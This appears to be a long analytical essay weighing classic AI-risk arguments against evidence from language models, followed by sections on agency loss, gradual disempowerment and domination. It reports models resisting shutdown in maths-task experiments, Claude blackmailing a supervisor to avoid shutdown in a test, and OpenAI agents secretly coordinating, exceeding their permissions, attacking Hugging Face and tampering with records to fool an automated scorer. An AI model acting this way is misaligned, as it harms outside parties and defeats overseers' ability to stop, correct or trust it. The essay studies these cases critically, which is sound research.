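Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, doubt that imitation produces maximisers. A model that became intelligent by imitating people should have goals roughly like theirs, and in conversation language models do seem to have vaguely human goals. The classic arguments, by contrast, usually relied on the assumption that a powerful system's goals are like a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for humanity.

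Salib and Goldstein also consider what the standard account predicted. In Bostrom's example, a machine that has to make exactly a million paperclips never stops checking its count. Models have since become much better at reasoning, but it is hard to imagine one fetching paperclips for a user and then counting them until it had used up the world's resources. The account's prediction failed here, but the test was easy for the models to pass, because a chat model doing a small task has little opportunity to consume resources.

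Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that training differs from evolution in a way that undermines MIRI's comparison between them. Evolution could not have made people care about genetic fitness itself, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model learns what helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty mean early in training, so later training can build on those concepts. He grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it, but training can more easily turn a concept into a motive if the system already has it.

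*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) makes the more sweeping argument that a language model has no drive of its own to survive, dominate or compete. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves or they die, and natural selection has given them drives that help them do it. A thirsty animal looks for water, whereas a drying river does nothing to refill itself. Heylighen thinks a language model is more like the river, because it produces text for other people and takes its goals from their prompts.

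Heylighen also thinks that no real intelligence could maximise a utility function over the whole world. The number of possible outcomes grows so quickly as the things that matter interact that no physically possible computer could evaluate them all. This is a version of the frame problem, the puzzle of how a reasoner can ignore what is irrelevant without first considering it. People manage because their values direct their attention. A language model absorbs those values along with the knowledge in its training text, and he thinks it could not be so capable without them. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models and that the scenario of convergent instrumental goals cannot arise.

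Heylighen replaces maximisation with an account of goals from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, in which achieving a goal in practice means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. A system that worked this way would resemble the paperclip machine that stops when it is 99 per cent sure of its count, and would have much less use for extra resources than a maximiser would.

Heylighen is right that nothing computes expected utility over every possible future, but a system can pursue a goal effectively without doing so. Stockfish beats every human player by searching some possible chess games and estimating the rest. Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe likewise requires only a system that makes plans and understands power. The point about drives is also weaker than it seems, because Omohundro's chess robot needed no evolved fear of death to resist shutdown. A goal from a user's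 prompt could similarly give a language model a reason to resist shutdown for as long as the task lasted.

### How training on long tasks changes them

Salib and Goldstein do not expect imitation to keep future systems safe. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's r1, begin as ordinary language models. Developers then train them to produce long chains of reasoning that end in correct answers, in fields like mathematics where a program can check the result. AlphaZero, which mastered board games with strategies people sometimes could not follow, learned in a very similar way. This training rewards a model for correct answers even if it reaches them in ways a person would not, so its goals may drift away from human ones.

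Even a maximiser might not pursue every goal on Bostrom's list. Salib argued in 2024 that, like human developers, an AI system deciding whether to build a more powerful version of itself has no way to ensure that the new system would share its goals.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and described it in a technical report in August 2026. Training had sometimes rewarded the models for getting around restrictions. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied the answer into its submission and received a reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent changed the time by giving itself more control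 over its computer than its developers had intended, and training rewarded this too.

Agents cheated more often over the course of the training runs that contributed to the incident, and in at least one run they also probed the surrounding infrastructure more often. OpenAI admits that the line between cheating and legitimate problem-solving is hard to draw, because developers often want a clever agent to find a shortcut. The agent with the post followed the instruction exactly. The reward depended on the time shown but not on whether the agent kept to the tools it had, which the developers also cared about.

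The first half of the standard account predicts this behaviour, and it arose in ordinary training, not in a test designed to provoke it. But it doesn't show that the models were trying to maximise reward. A habit of looking for workarounds whenever a task seems stuck would produce the same behaviour, and as Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge, a reward can shape behaviour without becoming the system's goal. Where workarounds earn no reward, a maximiser would stop looking for them, while a model that had only learned the habit would probably continue.

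### How human-like safe motives must be

Carlsmith wrote his essay as a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, speaking only for himself, shortly before taking a job at Anthropic. He accepts much of their argument, and thinks the motives of systems built with current techniques will probably remain strange in important ways. He also accepts that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world of almost no value.

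Carlsmith argues that an AI can be safe without having long-term goals that anyone would be happy to see optimised intensely. An AI that people trusted to shape the whole future without correction would need exactly the right goals, but one that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power can be much stranger. It only has to reject those opportunities in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier, which may fail on altered pictures that would not fool a human and still be reliable enough to use.

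Carlsmith relies on motives that apply to actions, like a person's refusal to steal, whereas the mathematical arguments for catastrophe are about systems that rank outcomes. If training could reliably produce the kind of system he describes, those arguments would not apply to it.

Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems to turn down power if they are cleverer than people and have alien drives. A system with even a few long-term goals might look for the nearest harmful plan that its scruples do not forbid. It might also pretend to have the right motives during training. The stranger its motives are, the harder it is for people to predict what it will do in new situations. If developers have to rely on early generations in this way, he wants them to move quickly to some other arrangement.

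He also complains that people who worry about alignment count a model's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence, but not its good behaviour. Models had already deceived people, resisted shutdown and tried to copy themselves elsewhere, but mostly for recognisable reasons. They were trying to be helpful or harmless, acting out a persona, or finishing a task. Some may also have come to value survival or power in itself. Carlsmith had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal, but he warned that this could change fast.

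### The shutdown experiments

If instrumental convergence applies to language models, a model with a task should resist being shut down before finishing it. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested this in a study that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) calls the most comprehensive so far. They gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model received a message saying that its next request would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

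Omohundro predicted this behaviour for the chess robot. An obedient model might also behave this way if it took the maths problems to be its real instructions. Thorstad finds the result unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

Clearer instructions help to separate the two readings. When the user's prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2 per cent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67 per cent with an explanation that it should shut down even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2 per cent when shutdown was given priority over every other instruction.

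Researchers at Google DeepMind then kept the stronger instructions and added that the model could comply by asking for the next problem. None of the three leading models they tested resisted any longer. Resistance also disappeared when they explained that the model was being shut down because a more capable system was going to replace it. An agent that valued its own survival should have resisted harder when told this, so the result favours confusion over self-preservation as the explanation.

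Thorstad's example of his dog fits the obedient models. The dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. He would rather eat it, other things being equal, but that preference does not determine what he does once someone has asked him not to. GPT-5 may similarly have preferred to finish the maths problems until someone clearly told it to stop. The standard account tends to assume that an agent that prefers to carry on will act on that preference when asked to stop, but most of these models did not.

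Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will too, unless developers do a lot to prevent it. He doubts that future systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The experiment was a single study of a single task, and nothing harmful depended on whether the model kept going. Only Grok 4 kept resisting after the instructions improved, and it already had a reputation for being unusually unsafe. The DeepMind results suggest that even the remaining resistance depended on the wording.

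These are good reasons not to infer a catastrophe from a list of maths problems. The argument about Grok 4 is weaker. Thorstad suggests that most of the results for the other 12 models count against widespread resistance, but the three most capable models resisted nearly every time before the instructions were improved. If resistance increases with capability, the finding that most models comply will soon stop being reassuring, but three models from 2025 are too few to establish such a trend.

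Compliance in a test is also weaker evidence than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues report that models exploit loopholes in evaluations and now more often distinguish tests from real use. A model that complied because it recognised the test would look the same as one that accepted being shut down.

In a better-known experiment, Claude read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic described the test when it released Claude 4 in 2025, and Lynch and colleagues also reported it.

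A confusing command cannot explain this behaviour. The model identified a threat to itself, found leverage over the person responsible and used it, as the standard account predicts. But the researchers had supplied both the threat and the means of countering it, and the expected next step would have been familiar from spy novels. The result shows that a model could connect these elements, but it is much weaker evidence about how often a model would do so where nobody had arranged them.

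Thorstad argues that the technical fixes researchers have proposed for the shutdown problem make systems considerably worse at their work. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how often systems would resist shutdown without the fixes.

### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

The Hugging Face incident is more informative than a test with an invented email inbox, because nobody designed it and the victims were real. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to do so. It ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task required an agent to retrieve a piece of data called a flag by exploiting one particular flaw in a program, and the instructions warned that any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation,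 but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

The fullest account of their reasons is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' private reasoning. Around 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

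The trouble began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of cases the specified flaw cannot be used to get the flag. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to end up on the message board.

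Within hours the agents had worked out what the flags must be, and they could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that their transcripts would also be checked to see how they had got the answer. OpenAI was not running any such check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to fool it. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the check worked.

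METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and list the reasons each one gave for joining. Most of the 100 gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
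| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of the agents seemed mainly interested in the scoring program, and about 30 per cent in solutions or other agents' records. On both OpenAI's and METR's accounts, the agents wanted a pass they had not earned. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks solutions mattered less, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had none.

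These figures are rough. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that read the transcripts, had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The transcripts also came from agents that had used the message board or taken part in the intrusion, so they are little evidence about the tens of thousands of agents that did neither.

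### Whether the standard account describes it

A pass on ExploitGym is a proxy for skill at using a particular flaw, and the agents pursued the pass rather than the skill. One noted that its approach might get the correct flag without using the specified flaw, but kept it as a backup. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Thorstad had argued from his conversation with GPT-4o that language models understand people too well to exploit gaps in their instructions. These agents understood what was intended and exploited the gap anyway, so proxy maximisation predicted their behaviour better than his argument did.

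"Maximisation" does not describe some of this behaviour well. Each agent needed only a single pass, so it could reach its target and stop, whereas a paperclip maximiser would keep making paperclips. The agents also made mistakes that would be odd for a maximiser. Some thought that Hugging Face might be hosting the programs they had to attack, and METR could not find out why. One agent invited the others to veto a risky plan but gave them only about 40 seconds to reply.

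Mistakes like these may partly reflect agents becoming erratic on long tasks, which would make them less like the paperclip machine. But erratic behaviour alone should have produced errors with no common direction. Instead, hundreds of agents worked for days towards much the same end, which hardly changed despite their many false beliefs, and they often corrected each other's wrong theories.

The evidence also fits instrumental convergence fairly well. The agents collected credentials, internet access and control of other people's computers, which they valued only as means. Many had only a vague idea of how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. This is close to Bostrom's idea that resources are worth having whatever one's goal is. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 per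 cent succeeded in small tests. In every case METR saw, they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that they were trying to get round human reviewers.

The agents also did not need a lasting goal for any of this. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, and new agents built another on 8 July. Each started from a prompt, as Heylighen says, and many of them independently arrived at the same means.

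The prediction did worst on survival. Agents repeatedly volunteered for experiments that could end their run or ruin their score, so that others could learn something. One still had a large part of its budget left when the others urged it to finish early. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too soon, so continuing was of little use to them. This fits the idea that survival is only a means and, at least for this model, counts against Todd's suggestion that training makes models value survival for its own sake. Some agents were less willing to take such risks. The one that first proposed using its final moments to send back information about the scoring program decided that the risk to its own task was too great, and deleted its script minutes before it finished.

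Neither half of the standard account explains why the agents helped each other. Most of them had different tasks, and an agent that wanted only to pass its own task had no reason to give up anything to help another agent pass. Selfish agents can benefit from cooperating, but METR found very little explicit trading and no sign of agents free-riding on others' work. The agents took on assignments and passed their notes to new agents before their own runs ended.

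OpenAI says that it trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and that the habit spread. In rare cases during training, agents had used improvised channels even when the tool was switched off, and training had reinforced this. The cooperation therefore looks like goal misgeneralisation, with the agents applying a lesson where their developers did not want it. Most of the agents gained nothing by cooperating, so a learned habit explains their behaviour better than the pursuit of reward does.

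The incident also tests the motives that Carlsmith wants to rely on. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One called it malicious and refused to take part. Another carried on using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked the other agents for their consent first. These scruples rarely made much difference. Of the 533 agents that were already on the board when the attack got going, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it.

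After the incident, OpenAI got more encouraging results when it repeated the evaluation with the software and instructions its models ordinarily run with. Their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by more than a factor of a hundred. As in the shutdown experiments, instructions mattered a great deal. But these were OpenAI's own preliminary tests, and the original instructions had already ruled out other routes to the flag. Rarity also doesn't give much protection when agents can talk to each other. Only about a fifth of the agents on the board were involved in the attack until one showed the rest a way in.

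The Decoder reports that Anthropic's agents have also escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents and establish what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives. Its own investigation did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose, or whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

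One of Thorstad's objections to the shutdown experiments does not apply to this incident, since the agents did real harm to people outside the test. The incident is less useful on the question he cares about most, whether such agents would resist being stopped. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside had ended their runs, so they had no chance to react. When Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day, some noticed that their access no longer worked and either told the others or decided to wait. But OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, after the period that METR examined. Their waiting at Hugging Face is therefore poor evidence that they would have accepted being stopped everywhere.

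## The case that serving people's endorsed interests can cost them their agency

An assistant could do only what its user wants, for years, and still leave her less able to run her own life. This differs from the case of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which did things that nobody at OpenAI wanted. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that very capable assistants will reduce people's agency unless their designers make them protect it. The assistant they describe understands its user, does not lie to her and does not seek power.

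Their argument is about what a user intends. Endorsed interests set a higher standard because they must survive informed reflection, so the argument needs an extra step before it applies to a system that serves them.

### How an assistant could change what people want

Mitelut and colleagues begin with how alignment researchers usually picture a person's intentions, as something that affects what the AI system does but is not itself affected by anything. But intentions come from upbringing, friends, politics and advertising, and people are naturally open to persuasion because they learn most of what they know from each other. An assistant that someone consults every day becomes another influence on their intentions.

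Some intentions are easier to satisfy than others. Suppose an assistant plans a woman's dinners and learns from whether she enjoys them. It pleases her 70 per cent of the time while she wants something new every night, but would please her 95 per cent of the time if she were content with five dishes that it plans well. The assistant can therefore do better either by learning more about food or by making her easier to please. Suggesting the five dishes slightly more often might be enough to make her content with them, and she would enjoy all five.

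Whether an assistant would drift this way depends on its training. If training scores each dinner separately, the assistant gets no reward for making her easier to please next month. If training rewards her satisfaction over a year, suggestions that narrow her tastes increase later rewards, and training can reinforce them even if the assistant doesn't understand why they work. This is why Mitelut and colleagues distinguish their concern from power-seeking. But they also claim that optimisation necessarily leads to a loss of agency, and the argument does not support that claim.

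*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a similar drift, called "value collapse", in which people move from a rich set of values towards thin aims that are easy to optimise. A woman who took up running for the fresh air and the company might end up caring mainly about her weekly distance.

Finally, Mitelut and colleagues argue that people have few defences against losing agency because they would not feel it happening. Psychologists distinguish the sense of agency, the feeling of being in control, from real control. On one theory, the brain predicts the result of a movement and produces the feeling of control when the prediction matches what the senses detect. This is a good way to tell whether you or somebody else moved your arm, but it does not tell you whether somebody else gave you the idea of moving it.

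The laboratory evidence mostly concerns simple actions over a few seconds, so it only weakly supports a claim about whole lives. Mitelut and colleagues also cite brain-scanning studies in which researchers predicted simple choices, such as which hand would press a button, several seconds in advance with better than chance accuracy. They suggest that a system could be said to pre-empt someone's agency if it can predict her choices with, for example, more than 30 per cent accuracy. But random guessing among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, and predicting a person's choice is different from making it for her, as when a friend knows what she will order. People also have defences that don't depend on introspection, such as relatives who tell them they have changed.

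The argument can be extended to an interest-tracking system, which follows changes in its user's endorsed interests whatever caused them. If the woman now thinks on reflection that five dishes suit her, a system that serves only those five tracks her interests. She might object if she learned how her tastes had narrowed, and informed reflection should include that knowledge. But she would be judging the change with preferences that the assistant had helped to form. A commenter on a forum summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* objected that people value having options, so an AI system that learned human values would learn this too. The author replied that human values are too flexible to give much protection.

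### A formal definition of preserving agency

Mitelut and colleagues define agency as the future availability of options that lead to well-being. A person needs several valuable goals to choose from and the means to achieve the one she picks. They call the first of these "non-domination", although someone can have plenty of options and still be subject to another's unchecked power. They write her agency at time t as

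F(t) = Σ f(gᵢ, t), summing over her goals gᵢ

where f scores each goal by how much it would add to her long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it. To judge an action, they add up the scores that the goals would have afterwards, each multiplied by a weight:

K′ = Σ Uᵢ × f(gᵢ, t + 1)

The weight Uᵢ is 1 if goal i keeps or gains value, and a penalty factor ζᵢ if it loses value. An agency-preserving assistant chooses the action with the highest sum of two terms: its estimate of how the user would rate the action, given what she intends, and K′, extended to everyone the action affects.

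The penalty is meant to stop a large gain in one goal from making up for the loss of another, but it fails when the loss is complete. Suppose a woman could learn the violin or start a business, and each goal scores 5. An action raises the business to 12 and makes the violin impossible. The violin now scores 0, and 0 multiplied by any penalty factor is still 0, so K′ is 12. The formula counts this as a gain over her previous 10. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the drop would work better. If the penalty equalled the drop, the action would score 12 − 5 = 7, and the assistant would leave things as they were unless she rated the action highly enough to make up the difference.

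A harder problem is that the assistant has to predict how each suggestion will affect the goals of everyone it touches. Mitelut and colleagues accept that a perfect calculation may be impossible and suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead. That would rule out slavery and censorship, but an assistant that gradually narrows someone's tastes violates none of the Declaration's articles.

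### What the simulations show

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the argument with simulations of a person who repeatedly chooses among four actions. In the simplest one, the actions pay 1, 4, 10 and 100 units, with probabilities of 100, 25, 10 and 1 per cent, so each is worth 1 unit on average. The person chooses at random 10,000 times while an AI system watches. The system uses temporal-difference learning, a standard method that adjusts an estimate a little after each new result. Here the rule is roughly

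new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

All four actions are equally good, but the system seldom rates them equally. Averaged over ten runs, it rated them best 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time respectively. Its estimates depend heavily on recent luck. One win on the riskiest action raises the estimate for that action to at least 10, and it then takes at least 22 losses in a row to bring the estimate back below 1. Mitelut and colleagues accept that this bias can be fixed, and it does no harm while the system only observes.

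In the later simulations, the value of each action to the person also changes over time.

| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| The values drift at random, with no AI system | The person chooses all four actions about equally often |
| The AI system recommends an action and slightly raises its value | The person increasingly chooses one action, and gets much more reward |
| The same, but the AI system knows only the starting values | The choices still narrow, though less |
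| The same, but with a limit on how far the AI system can move the values | The person keeps choosing a range of actions |

The AI system's influence was only one two-hundredth as strong as the random changes, but random changes mostly cancel out. If each one is about 1 unit, then after 10,000 of them a value will typically be about 100 units (the square root of 10,000) from where it began. But 10,000 nudges of 0.005 in the same direction add up to 50 units. The most useful lesson of the simulations is probably that a weak influence can matter a great deal if it always pushes the same way.

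The simulations show that if recommending something makes people value it more, repeated recommendations can narrow what people choose. They do not test the more controversial step, that a system will learn to shape people's intentions because this makes them easier to satisfy. The researchers built the nudge into the system, so the system does not learn it and would keep nudging even if it gained nothing by doing so.

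The simulated person may also not have lost any agency. She can still pick any of the four actions, and she gets more reward than she did without the AI system. Someone who tries four cafés and settles on a favourite has not lost her freedom to go elsewhere. She would be worse off if the other three closed, or if she could no longer imagine wanting to visit them, but the simulation cannot represent either possibility.

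### Losing practice at caring

An assistant might also affect someone's agency without changing her preferences. In *Human Compatible*, Russell worried that as machines take over more work, people will lose the knowledge they need to maintain their civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". He called this enfeeblement. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that people could lose something more basic than knowledge, the capacity to care about things.

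By care, Rousse means finding that things matter and acting accordingly. This is morally neutral, since a drug cartel cares about its business just as a medical charity does. He describes it as a set of four skills that people keep up by using them:

- noticing that something matters before working out whether it is useful
- putting a vague concern into words
- committing to a person or a project without any guarantee that it will turn out well
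- coordinating with other people by making requests and promises, and putting things right when they go wrong

Suppose a man's friend loses her father, and he asks an assistant to write to her. The letter is kinder and better phrased than one he would have written, and it comforts her. He would endorse sending it even after careful reflection, because he wants her to feel better. But writing it himself would have made him think about what her father meant to her and how he could offer to help. If an assistant writes all his difficult letters for ten years, he may become someone who hardly thinks about such things.

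A system that does what is good for the man, and not just what he asks for, might avoid this. Rousse draws on the writer Brian Christian, who points out that good carers often go against a person's immediate wishes to help them live a fuller life. A good assistant might ask the man what he remembers about his friend's father and let the man do the writing himself.

But Rousse also thinks that people form their values by caring about things, talking about them and committing to them, so those values do not exist in advance for a system to find. If that is right, it creates a problem for the idea of endorsed interests, because a system working out what someone would accept after informed reflection has to assume that she is capable of that reflection. If an assistant does most of her thinking about what matters, she may no longer get much practice at the judgement the assistant is trying to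 track.

Rousse offers a philosophical argument and no data. The risk he describes depends on which tasks people hand over. A parent who never has to fill in another form may have more time and patience for her children. Rich people have had servants for thousands of years, and many still cared intensely about politics, art or horses. But servants rarely decided what their employers should find important, whereas people already ask AI systems to help them decide that. His argument is more convincing for tasks in which the effort is part of caring, such as apologising, than for tasks that only take up time.

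### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply a related argument to whole societies in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do most of what people do, and do it better, institutions will have less reason to serve people's interests.

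Suppose a government raises £80 of every £100 in tax from wages and the rest from profits. If half the workers go on strike, it loses at least £40. If AI then comes to do most of the work, so that wages provide £5 and the profits of AI companies provide £95, the same strike costs the government £2.50. People still have the right to strike, but it no longer gives them much influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by AI profits will have little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

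They expect changes in one area to make it harder to resist changes in another. AI could give states far more influence over culture and behaviour, which might make it harder for citizens to organise. Culture could also change as AI systems produce more of what people read and watch. They conclude that the loss of influence could become permanent and might end in human extinction, since keeping people alive and well takes resources that could go to other things. They think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

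*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, connects this argument to individual users. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with fully independent AI systems. If the people in such teams let the AI's judgement replace their own, the teams' work may reflect human values less well. The teams could still win because they are faster, and more and more of the economy would then run on such work.

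Much of this could happen even if every AI system did what its operator intended.

| Step | What drives it | Does it need a misaligned AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms and governments replace workers with AI | AI is cheaper or better | No |
| Managers and officials leave more decisions to AI | Those who check everything fall behind | No |
| Institutions depend less on people | They need fewer workers, soldiers and taxpayers | No |
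| Institutions stop serving people | Serving people no longer helps the institution | No, but the institution or its leaders must care little about people for their own sake |
| People fail to reverse the change | They cannot organise, or do not see what is happening | Perhaps, because aligned systems could warn them and help them organise |

The last two steps are the most doubtful. Many critics think that if AI systems did follow their operators' wishes, some people would keep control. Consider two firms with equally good AI systems. One lets its system make every decision in seconds, while the directors of the other spend a week discussing each decision. The slower firm will probably fail, so competition seems to force people out even if they would rather stay involved. But the slower firm's directors can let their system run the business just as quickly and keep only the power to replace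 it and to decide how to spend the profits. If the system is aligned with them, they should lose very little by doing this.

This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it is less reassuring for people who own no shares. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that if AI remains a tool, the outcome for everyone else depends on how much the people who control it care about them, so the alignment problem moves from the machines to their owners. The paper accepts that laws could protect people if those laws remained binding after people had lost their leverage.

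*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, is more optimistic about politics and predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments might come to need voters so little that elections have less effect, which could happen even if people keep the vote, as they probably will.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so society in their scenario slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People have fought over new technologies and changed how those technologies developed. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing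 their jobs to AI could similarly lead people to organise long before most of the jobs had gone.

The timing matters because people would be resisting while employers and governments still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might weaken later, but they don't show that it would fail while it was strong. Jedlička expects a wider range of possible futures, including serious social conflict and sudden reversals. His objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win.

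### What the versions share

These arguments apply even to systems that don't grab power and whose goals aren't obviously wrong, although one can argue that any goal that leaves out agency is wrong. In each case, somebody has a good reason to accept every step. The woman enjoys tonight's dinner, the man's friend is glad of the letter, and the firm saves money.

The losses are different, though: the woman's preferences narrow, the man gets out of the habit of working out what matters to him, and the citizens lose their bargaining power. Mitelut and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems far more capable than people, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires AI to replace a large share of human work, but the man's case requires only an assistant that writes good letters. He could also reverse his loss by writing the next letter himself, even if he does it badly at first, whereas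 citizens cannot get their bargaining power back just by deciding to.

The arguments also differ in who endorses the steps. The woman chooses her own dinners, but workers who lose their jobs to AI may never have agreed to be replaced, so gradual disempowerment is not a clear case of a system serving everyone's endorsed interests. It is more like overfishing, in which each boat gains by catching more and all end up with less. Even aligned assistants might not prevent such an outcome if each served only its own user, though they could help their users negotiate limits.

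Even when one person makes all the choices, she may endorse each one but not their combined result. She might happily hand over any one of a hundred tasks but refuse to hand over all of them. An assistant that asks only about the next task will never learn that she objects to handing over all hundred.

### Whether this is ordinary delegation

People have always delegated tasks to others and have mostly gained by it. Few people in rich countries could grow their own food, set a broken leg or draft a will, but they have far more options than their ancestors, who had to do more for themselves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats delegation as a basic mechanism of human organisations. *Who's in Charge?* holds that deferring to an AI system is not in itself disempowering or a problem.

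Mitelut and colleagues consider the objection that giving up agency to AI in return for a safer life might resemble earlier bargains. Single cells gave up their independence to form larger organisms, and people give up minor liberties to live together. Mitelut and colleagues reply that it is unclear who could make such a decision for humanity. They also doubt that it will ever be safe to hand over nearly all agency to a technology whose abilities have no clear limit.

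That reply is about handing over nearly everything, so it does not help much with smaller cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a more useful test, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they lose the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements, and have no realistic way of getting it back. Depending on AI, or letting it take over for a while, is not enough. By this test, modern farming has not permanently disempowered people. Most could not go back to feeding themselves, but they can choose what to buy and vote for governments that regulate food.

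Someone may keep the right to revise an arrangement without being able to use it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in business decisions, borrows the distinction between formal and real authority from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. If an AI system picks three options out of fifty, describes them, and asks a manager to choose, she has all the formal authority, but the system has already made most of the decision.

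A woman who hires an accountant faces the same problem but has several protections. She can ask another accountant to check the work. The accountant needs the fee she pays. She still makes her other decisions herself, so she stays in practice. And because accountants are human, people will still know how to do accounts even if she forgets.

These protections would be weaker if AI systems did everyone's accounts, checked each other's work, and advised her on her job, her marriage and her vote. Past delegation mostly moved knowledge and power from some people to others. So the objection defeats the claim that relying on AI always reduces agency, but past experience is a much weaker guide to what happens when people hand over many parts of their lives at once and few other people keep the skills.

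Designers could try to keep people in practice. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes that an assistant should sometimes work more slowly, ask for confirmation or offer alternatives, because the user's long-term control can matter more than a quick result. But *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, found signs of a tension between supporting agency and training models to follow instructions. It also acknowledges that some users may prefer assistants that score lower. An interest-tracking system would add such delays only for users who would accept them on reflection, and some people would probably prefer to save the time.

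## The case that a benevolent AI would still dominate us

Someone could keep all her skills, have plenty of options and get everything she wants from an AI system, yet still be unfree if the system could take it all away whenever it chose. This idea comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that dates back to ancient Rome and whose leading modern defender is Philip Pettit. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) uses it to argue that people should not want even a perfectly kind superintelligence.

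### Freedom under a kind master

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, understands freedom as non-domination. A person is free when nobody has the power to interfere at will in the choices that matter most in her society, such as where to live, what to say and whom to associate with. The Romans' example of an unfree person was the slave. A kind master might let a slave live as he liked for years without giving him an order, but Pettit holds that the slave is still unfree, because he does everything by his master's permission. The slave would count as free during those years if freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you.

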